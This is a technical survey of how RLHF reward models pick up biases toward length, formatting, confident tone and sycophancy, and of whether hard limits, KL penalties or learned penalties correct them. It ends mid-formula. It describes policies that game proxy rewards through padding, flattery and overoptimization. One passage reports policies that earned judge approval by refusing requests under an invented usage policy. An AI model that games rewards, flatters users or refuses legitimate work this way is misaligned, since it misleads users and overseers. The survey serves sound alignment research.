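# Hard Constraints versus Learned Penalties for Correcting Known Reward Model Biases

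## How reward models acquire biases and where they can be corrected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Annotators compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then train the language model (the policy) to write responses that score higher. The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the quality developers want. The two differ wherever the reward model gives too much or too little credit for some feature of a response. Once developers know of such a bias, they can impose a rule from outside, such as a cap on length, or learn a correction from further data.

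A user asks about the health benefits of regular exercise. One response says in ten words that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. Another makes much the same points in 41 words and is no better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of this kind, and the models preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. A policy trained against such scores can raise them by padding its answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found this on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open-ended questions that people had compared. The policy's average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230 during training. A comparison of answers of similar length from before and after training showed that only 2% of the improvement in score came from anything other than length.

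### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic three-step pipeline: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the policy against the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a number.

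Annotators supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores, so the fitting step needs a formula that links them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, annotators should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one response scores one point higher, they should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, which adjusts the gaps between scores to fit the labels as well as possible.

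This loss does not depend on why an annotator chose a response. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is then the logarithm of 0.56/0.44, about 0.24, in favor of the longer answer. A reward model with that gap has fit its labels correctly and reproduced their bias toward longer answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the data determine only the differences between scores.

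### From a score to a policy

If training simply maximized the score, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge for drift. They keep a copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and measure how far the policy π has moved from it by the KL divergence, the average over the policy's responses of log(π/π_ref). Training then maximizes

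E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, and β is the KL weight. A smaller β makes drift cheaper and optimization stronger. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity.)

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when two distributions match, so the maximum lies at π = π*.

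If the proxy reward is the sum of true quality q and an excess reward b due to bias, its exponential factors into exp(q/β) · exp(b/β), so the bias multiplies a response's odds by exp(b/β) whatever its quality. Singhal and colleagues found that always guessing the longer answer matches 55.7% of the human labels in the WebGPT data. If that were purely a preference for length between equally good answers, it would correspond to a score gap of 0.23. At their KL weight of 0.04, the factor is exp(0.23/0.04), so a policy that started out writing the short and long versions equally often would, at the optimum, write the long one about 300 times as often. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and some of the longer answers surely deserved to win, so this figure is an illustration of the mechanism rather than a prediction about any particular model.

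Training algorithms, such as the commonly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), only approximate this optimum. In GRPO, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each, usually dividing by the group's standard deviation too. It then makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Excess reward for a feature affects the update only if the responses differ in that feature. If every response in the group flatters the user to the same degree, subtracting the mean cancels the excess reward for flattery.

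Best-of-N sampling applies the same pressure without any training. It samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the effect as a reweighting, in which a response that outscores a fraction u of the model's usual responses becomes about N · u^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never chosen.

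### Where the four biases come from

Human labels favor longer responses only mildly. On two other datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined, one with upvotes on technical questions and one with synthetic dialogues, picking the longer response matched 59.6% and 63.1% of the labels. The reward models favored length much more strongly, with correlations between length and score of 0.55 to 0.72 across sets of eight responses to the same prompt. To find out why, the researchers tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the reward model barely learned to tell the two responses apart. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer response. Length is easier to learn than other qualities, so a small set of easy examples can dominate what the model learns.

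Formatting bias enters reward models through annotators and, increasingly, through the AI judges that replace them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected responses in several large datasets and found that both people and GPT-4 favored bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that a reward signal from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and linguistic habits. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a popular training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A small amount of biased data can strongly affect a reward model. When Zhang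 and colleagues trained one on data with no list-formatted examples, it preferred lists in 51% of otherwise identical pairs. Adding pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%.

Reward models' bias toward confident text may arise because annotators punish doubt more than they reward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the four datasets used to train an open reward model. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). Hedges such as "perhaps" were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% against 4.47%), and in direct comparisons hedged texts lost to both emphatic and plain ones. The reward model amplified these small differences, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

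*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) did find that annotators preferred more assertive outputs when tone was varied. Assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether a text contained errors. The two results are compatible because the other result comes from texts in which strong markers of any kind are rare, while these texts were written to vary in assertiveness. Under either account, hedged answers are less preferred. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when two responses differed only in stated confidence, reward models favored the more confident one.

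The bias toward agreeing with the user, called sycophancy when the agreement is undeserved, has been studied the most, but the findings on it are the least settled. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. A second experiment suggests that part of the problem is annotator error. Crowd-workers without internet access compared well-written endorsements of a misconception with explanations of why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Annotators who cannot tell which answer is true may reward the agreeable one even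 if they don't value agreement itself.

Newer evidence suggests it is too broad to say that reward models learn to favor agreement because people like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded 41,783 interactions from three human preference datasets and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred response was more often the more validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 in the multi-country Community Alignment dataset. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Many of the clearest gaps appeared where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Where agreement was not appropriate, the results varied by dataset. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena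 and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Even a dataset full of valid claims, which rewards agreement for good reasons, can teach a reward model a general link between agreement and reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can shift the relative reward of the two groups, so a dataset with few such pairs provides little information about when to agree with the user and when to correct them. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 study, found that five reward models still switched their preference from a correct answer to the user's wrong suggestion in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the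 test.

### Why more labels may not help

Even with a lot of data, a reward model often cannot learn which features matter, because useful and useless features tend to occur together. Complete answers, for example, tend to be long. If a dataset contains hardly any answers that are both short and complete, a reward function based on completeness and one based on length will fit the labels about equally well. Separating them takes examples of every combination of length and completeness, which ordinary preference data may not contain. People are also sometimes right to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on prompts where annotators favor the longer response and where suppressing length removes information.

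Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such correlations harm reward models. They took responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, generated preference labels from a known mix of the two, and varied how strongly the ratings were correlated in the training data. On new examples with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% at zero correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On examples with the opposite correlation, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, would not have revealed most of this harm. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found the same problem in simulated control tasks, where reward models classified pairs accurately but produced policies that did badly on the true reward, even with more data.

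Reward models can also acquire biases when users rate answers to their own prompts, because users' preferences are then correlated with what they ask. Medical experts, for example, ask specialized questions and like answers full of jargon, so the reward model may learn to reward jargon in general. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a version of this in which raters who cared about helpfulness saw only one type of prompt and raters who cared about harmlessness saw only another. When they swapped the prompts, the reward models' accuracy fell to just under 55%, close to guessing.

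The judgment that a feature is spurious has to come from somewhere other than the original labels. A developer can write it down as a rule. Alternatively, the developer can collect or construct new comparisons that break the correlation, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is the complete one, and train a model on them.

### Three questions about any correction

Papers sort corrections in many ways, often by stage of the pipeline. Three questions do more to predict how a correction will behave.

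A correction may act on the output, as when software rejects any response over a length limit. It may act on the reward, by changing a response's score. It may also act on the training update. In one intervention, Singhal and colleagues let the policy write overlong responses but replaced them with others from the batch before each update, so the policy never learned from them. A correction that acts only during training provides no check on the model's outputs afterward.

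A correction for reward model bias can be written as a rule, like a token counter, or learned from data, like a retrained reward model or a classifier that detects flattery. A written correction applies exactly as stated, even to prompts its author never considered, while a learned one can respond to context within the limits of its data.

A correction for a known bias can set either a limit on the biased behavior or a penalty for it. For length bias, the limit might be 300 words, or the penalty might be 0.01 points for each extra word. Under the penalty, the policy keeps adding words as long as the reward model gives more than 0.01 points for each one, so the final length depends on the size of the bias and the strength of optimization. With a limit, the developer sets the length in advance and then finds out how much reward is lost by enforcing it. The two can be mathematically linked.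 Shapira and colleagues start from the limit that training must not make the policy endorse false beliefs more often than the reference policy does, and derive the penalty weight that achieves it.

A hard constraint is a hand-written limit applied outside the reward model. A fixed penalty is also hand-written, but it lowers the reward by a measured feature times a constant weight. A learned penalty gets its measurement, its weight or both from data.

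| Correction | Acts on | Written or learned | Level or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting responses over a word limit | Output | Written | Level |
| Format check that zeroes the reward on failure | Reward | Written | Level |
| Constant charge per extra token | Reward | Written | Price |
| KL weight (β) | Reward or training update, depending on the code | Written | Price |
| Maximum permitted KL divergence | Training update | Written | Level |
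| Reward model retrained on balanced pairs | Reward | Learned | Price, implicit in the scores |
| Score from a flattery detector, subtracted from the reward | Reward | Learned measurement, often a written weight | Price |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | Output | Written | Neither |

Common terminology blurs the distinction between constraints and penalties. Singhal and colleagues call the KL term an important constraint on optimization, and the survey by Wang and colleagues describes the policy as constrained by a KL penalty. In both papers' formulas, the term is a penalty subtracted from the reward, so the policy can drift any distance from the reference model if the reward is high enough. A hard KL constraint would set a maximum divergence that the policy could not exceed.

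Instructions can sound like strict rules even though nothing enforces them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma produced preference labels using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The study then fitted these labels with a reward model that adds up weighted scores for separate behaviors. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, which means the labels rewarded it despite the constitution.

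The same study tries a correction that is partly written and partly learned. It requires weights on desirable behaviors to be zero or above and weights on undesirable ones to be zero or below, and learns their values from data within those limits. A filter that blocks every response scoring above a written threshold on a trained classifier also combines the two.

### What would count as evidence

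A hard constraint is most likely to work when a program can measure the feature exactly and the right level varies little between prompts. A token count, for example, stays accurate however hard the policy is trained against it. To show that the constraint works, an experiment would need to find that the feature stays at its required level as β falls or N rises, and that human judges find the responses no worse, including on prompts that call for a long answer. If quality drops on those prompts, the developer has overcorrected.

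Agreement is a more natural target for learned corrections because it is appropriate on some prompts and not on others. Lambert describes verbosity and formatting habits as easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, which often falls outside the criteria that annotators receive. Evidence for a learned correction should show that agreement with false claims falls while agreement with true ones stays the same, on prompts unlike those in the correction's training data. This result should also hold after the policy has trained against the correction. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical agreement detector is noisy and that optimization can exploit its systematic errors.

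Some results are weaker evidence about a correction than they seem. A fall in proxy reward doesn't count against a correction, because removing a bias lowers the scores of responses that the bias had inflated. A fall in the targeted feature is weak evidence of success if nobody measured the other features, because a policy pushed to write shorter responses may become more flattering or overconfident instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats this shift as a failure in its own right. A judge that shares the reward model's bias will also give a policy lower scores for losing that bias. Singhal and colleagues relied partly on simulated annotators and cautioned that these might themselves favor longer answers.

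## How optimization amplifies a known bias and what a KL limit changes

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much a known bias will grow. Shapira and colleagues proved that the change in any feature of a policy's responses depends on how that feature varies with the reward across the reference policy's responses. They applied the result to sycophancy, but it also holds for length, formatting and tone.

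### The covariance rule

Let g be the feature of interest, such as a response's length, or a 1 for agreement and a 0 for disagreement. Under the optimal policy, the average of g is E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Subtracting the old average gives

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

which is exact for any β. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. The constant has no covariance with anything, which leaves

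E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β.

For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a fraction p of responses, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between responses with and without it. If the reference policy endorses a user's false belief half the time and endorsements score 0.2 points higher on average, the endorsement rate rises by about 5 percentage points at β = 1 and about 10 at β = 0.5. If the reference policy endorses the belief only 2% of the time, the same gap adds less than half a percentage point at β = 1.

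The rule also holds partway through optimization. As 1/β increases, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g with the reward under the current policy, so a developer can track this covariance to see whether a bias is still growing.

Best-of-N sampling makes a response N · u^(N−1) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where u is the fraction of the reference policy's responses that it outscores. The average of g therefore changes by exactly N · Cov_ref(g, u^(N−1)), which depends on the reward model only through how it ranks responses. If agreeing and correcting responses are equally common, and they sit on average at the 55th and 45th percentiles respectively, best-of-2 raises the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 55%.

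### How rare high scores reverse the drift

The first-order rule compares average scores, but strong optimization depends mostly on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt on which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. If 1% of corrections score 5 and the reference policy agrees half the time, agreement has the higher average score (1 against 0.05), so weak optimization raises the agreement rate, from 50% to 60% at β = 2. The rate falls to 52% at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is only 3%, because the policy mostly produces the rare corrections that score 5. Best-of-N sampling also raises agreement at first, to 92% at N = 16, but lowers it to under 1% at N = 1,000, where the samples almost always include a correction that scores 5.

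Sycophancy can also fall in a test at low optimization pressure and then rise in a longer training run if a few flattering responses score extremely well. To predict a long run, a developer therefore needs to examine the top of the score distribution as well as the averages.

### Testing the prediction on false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, half with instructions to support the user's stance and half with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

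The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not help.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N on responses from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the rest. Optimization therefore made answers more accurate on the majority of prompts, and an average over all prompts could hide the harm on the minority. An off-the-shelf RLHF version of that model was also more sycophantic than the version it was trained from. This fits the theory but does not isolate the cause.

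The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the winning responses, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on scripted responses carries over to ordinary ones. The researchers also note that their instructions may have changed features other than agreement. Supportive responses may sound warmer or more assertive, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. This matters little for predicting drift, but it matters a lot for correcting it, because a penalty on agreement targets the wrong feature if the reward model is actually rewarding confident tone.

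### What a KL limit leaves unchanged

In theory, raising the KL weight β and setting a maximum KL divergence lead to the same set of policies, because for any achievable maximum, some value of β gives an optimal policy with exactly that divergence.

To first order, the KL divergence of the optimal policy is Var_ref(r) / (2β²). Solving for β and substituting into the covariance rule gives the drift of any feature, in units of that feature's standard deviation:

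drift ≈ corr_ref(g, r) · √(2 · KL).

The KL limit appears only in the square root, which is the same for every feature, so tightening the limit shrinks the unwanted drift and the wanted improvement by the same factor. The ratio between them depends on the correlations, and only changing the reward or restricting the feature itself alters that ratio.

Suppose, for example, that quality and length both follow standard normal distributions in the reference policy's responses, with a correlation of 0.5 because better answers tend to be longer. The true reward is quality, and the proxy reward is quality plus half of length. The drift formula is exact for normal distributions. The table gives the gains in standard deviations and KL in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

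| Correction | KL | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.89 | 1.51 |
| Tighter KL limit | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Length term removed from the reward | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Length held at its starting level | 2 | 1.73 | 0 |

Cutting KL from 2 to 0.5, which requires doubling β, halves the gains in both quality and length. Length still grows by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation gained in quality. Only a KL limit of zero stops length from growing, and it also stops all improvement.

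Removing the length term improves both columns because the policy no longer uses part of its KL budget on padding. Length still rises by one standard deviation because better answers are longer. A developer who mistook that growth for leftover bias and suppressed it would overcorrect.

Holding length fixed, as a strict cap might, gives lower quality than no correction, because the policy can then improve only the part of quality that is unrelated to length. The restriction may still be worthwhile if length has drawbacks that the quality measure leaves out, such as taking more of readers' time. It is better than no correction once each extra standard deviation of length does more harm than losing about 0.10 standard deviations of quality.

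This example makes bias correction easier for every method because the bias is the same on every prompt, the developer knows its exact size, and the reward model works as described on every response.

### Why known biases are cheap in KL

A policy can adopt a bad habit without moving far from the reference policy. Raising a habit from 10% of responses to 50%, with nothing else changed, produces a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats. Raising it from 10% to 100% produces 2.3 nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and most runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150 by their measure. A limit anywhere near that level would hardly restrict a single habit. Reference policies already write long, heavily formatted and agreeable answers fairly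 often, so these habits are among those that can expand with the least KL divergence.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines a related case, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. Its KL penalty adds up a contribution from each token whose probability changes, so changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole chain of reasoning. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, the policy can collapse onto one answer with little penalty. An opening compliment or a closing offer of more help also takes up only a few words.

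*ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties on models that had already begun to overoptimize, using the best checkpoint so far as the reference policy. At β = 0.1, training improved briefly but still became unstable. According to the paper, a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts without incurring a large penalty if the reference policy already produces them. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged all changes alike.

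A KL penalty can also preserve a bias that training would have reduced. On the prompts where Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favored correction, a tighter KL limit would slow the decline in sycophancy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in training against a checker that accepted some exploits as well as correct answers. In one setting, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of exploits. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 eliminated that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty pulled the policy back toward the base model's mix of accepted answers.

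### When more optimization lowers true quality

In the worked example, quality keeps rising however far the policy moves, but with real reward models it can eventually fall. The classic measurements of this come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human labelers. Its "gold" score counted as the true reward, and it labeled 100,000 comparisons for training and testing proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

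The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well (a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two):

- best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

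Independent random noise in the reward cannot explain the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are both normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward is real. That share is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never drop. The drop means that the proxy's errors get worse, or at least change in character, as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

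A KL limit ought to help because it can stop the policy before the gold score declines. Gao and colleagues found that it helped only in the way that ending training early would. Across policies trained with different KL weights, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A higher weight kept the policy closer to that point, but at any given distance it raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. They set the KL weight to zero in their other experiments, although PPO still limited how far each update moved the policy.

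Coste and colleagues repeated the setup with open models and randomly flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single reward model, they needed a KL weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced final performance. When they used several reward models to score each response conservatively, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked best when another method had already reduced the errors in the reward.

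Gold scores are imperfect evidence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Some policies earned high scores from it by refusing the user's request, citing an invented usage policy and declaring the refusal appropriate. A rising gold score shows that a policy has avoided errors specific to the proxy, but the policy may still be exploiting errors that the proxy and the gold model share, plausibly including a preference for long or confident answers.

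### Heavy-tailed errors

The distribution of the reward model's errors determines whether a KL limit can offer any guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain an arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no improvement in quality.

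The policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by occasionally producing an extremely overrated response. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³. The reference policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy that does so once in a thousand responses raises the average reward by more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats. Targeting larger errors proportionally less often requires even less divergence. With normally distributed errors, the same strategy requires more divergence as the target rises, because large errors become rare so quickly. Under the 1/t³ distribution, a cap on KL is no safer than a KL penalty, because the exploit barely increases KL.

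The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality then grows without bound as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Tests of two open reward models found mostly light tails in their score distributions. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores also had little success. Inserting the best sequence into 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

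A length or formatting bias probably does not have a heavy tail, because a response's length and number of lists are limited. The bigger problem is the condition that errors be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model whose errors are large for mediocre responses and zero for very good and very bad ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet strong optimization selects mediocre responses, because only they can be greatly overrated. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall.

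### Limits other than KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average over the policy's responses of π/π_ref − 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a response that has become a thousand times as likely adds far more to chi-squared than to KL. Their theorem starts from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations, it guarantees that

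true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

In the quality-and-length example, ρ is 0.94. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the theorem guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.60, and the actual gain is 0.94. At a KL divergence of 2, the guarantee is −0.42, and the actual gain is 1.89. The guarantees are lower than the actual gains because they have to cover every true reward with the same correlation, including ones much less favorable than this one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train directly for the worst of these possible true rewards. Their sharper bound raises the guaranteed gain to 0.67 at a KL divergence of 0.5 and leaves it almost unchanged at 2.

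Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Results with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between runs, so the 0.13-point advantage of chi-squared is weak evidence. The collapse without a penalty is much clearer, and it is compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal distances from the start, because a penalty that doesn't improve the best achievable result can still prevent a collapse when training isn't stopped in time.

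Switching to a chi-squared penalty does not change the mix of bias and improvement either. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises linearly with its reward, if the penalty is strong enough to keep every factor positive. Each feature then shifts in proportion to its covariance with the reward, as it does to first order under KL. The chi-squared penalty removes the sensitivity to rare high scores but leaves the ratio of length to quality at 0.8 in the example.

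Several newer methods try to restrict the direction of drift as well as its distance. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, steer the policy away from tokens that would not occur in the reward model's training data. They had found that their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving responses without such tokens, but only 58.1% when the responses contained them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces SignCert-PO, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. On a summarization task, it reached a higher peak gold score than a KL penalty did at any weight tested.

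In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large gradients, which favors policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. They argue that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, as when an unusual format convinces a judge that a wrong answer is right. Their method outperformed a KL penalty in RLHF and on math problems graded by rules or by a language model.

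These methods suit errors that arise in unfamiliar or unstable regions, but many known biases arise in neither. Long answers and lists are common in the preference data from which the reward model learned to favor them, so a method that keeps the policy close to that data will still allow them. A length bias can also be smooth, with each added sentence raising the score a little. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

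### Early stopping and current practice

Early stopping needs no extra term in the reward. Developers save checkpoints during training, evaluate them with something other than the proxy reward, and keep the best one. Gao and colleagues found that early stopping achieves whatever a KL penalty would. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) likewise compares the effect of its own penalty to that of early stopping, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

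Stopping early has the same main weakness as a KL limit, because if length and quality grow together in a fixed ratio, an earlier checkpoint has less of both. If the evaluation used to choose the checkpoint also favors long answers, the developer will stop too late. KL divergence is an unreliable guide to when to stop. Reinforcement learning reaches the same gold score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N, so a threshold chosen for one method does not carry over to the other.

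Developers who use a KL penalty usually apply it to each token, while the reward model's score typically arrives at the end of the response, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty behave more like a limit.

Whether to include a KL penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. The textbook still describes the penalty as typical when training against a learned reward model. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped it for tasks such as math, where a program can check the answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two more examples from 2025. The team behind one of them argued that a large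 departure from the starting model is fine if it supports better reasoning. The same paper describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a flawed reward without repairing it.

The division is not strict. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained against learned judges without a KL term because they had not seen it improve performance. When the judges were simpler ones that gave a score without reasoning first, the trained policies showed the familiar pattern of rising training reward and falling gold score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is riskier with reward models and language-model judges than with rule-based checks.

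## Required levels versus penalty weights

A KL limit shrinks wanted and unwanted changes alike, so stopping one feature from growing requires a correction aimed at that feature. For length, a developer could require responses to average at most 300 tokens, or could subtract 0.01 points from the reward for each token. The penalty sets only the deduction per token, so the resulting length can vary widely.

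Suppose the reference policy's response lengths are approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 250 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. The reward model adds b points per token, and the rest of the score is unrelated to length. Under a penalty of c points per token, the optimal policy's mean length is 250 + 10,000 · (b − c)/β.

| Reward model's bonus per token | KL weight (β) | Mean length with a penalty of 0.01 | Penalty that gives a mean of 300 |
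|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.1 | 450 | 0.0115 |
| 0.012 | 0.05 | 650 | 0.01175 |
| 0.009 | 0.1 | 150 | 0.0085 |

The same penalty weight leads to average lengths from 150 to 650 tokens. Halving the KL weight adds 200 tokens, and switching to a reward model with a somewhat smaller length bias removes 300. A required average of 300 tokens means the same thing in every row, but meeting it takes a different penalty weight each time. Because the requirement applies to the average, the policy can still write 900 tokens when a question needs them, which a 300-token cap on each response would forbid.

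### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. The least obvious of their three reasons is that sometimes no penalty weight produces the right solution.

Their example has a single adjustable number x between 0 and π/2. The loss is cos x, and sin x can stand for the amount of some unwanted feature, so raising x lowers the loss but adds more of the feature. If the feature may not exceed 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. A developer using a penalty would instead minimize

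cos x + c · sin x.

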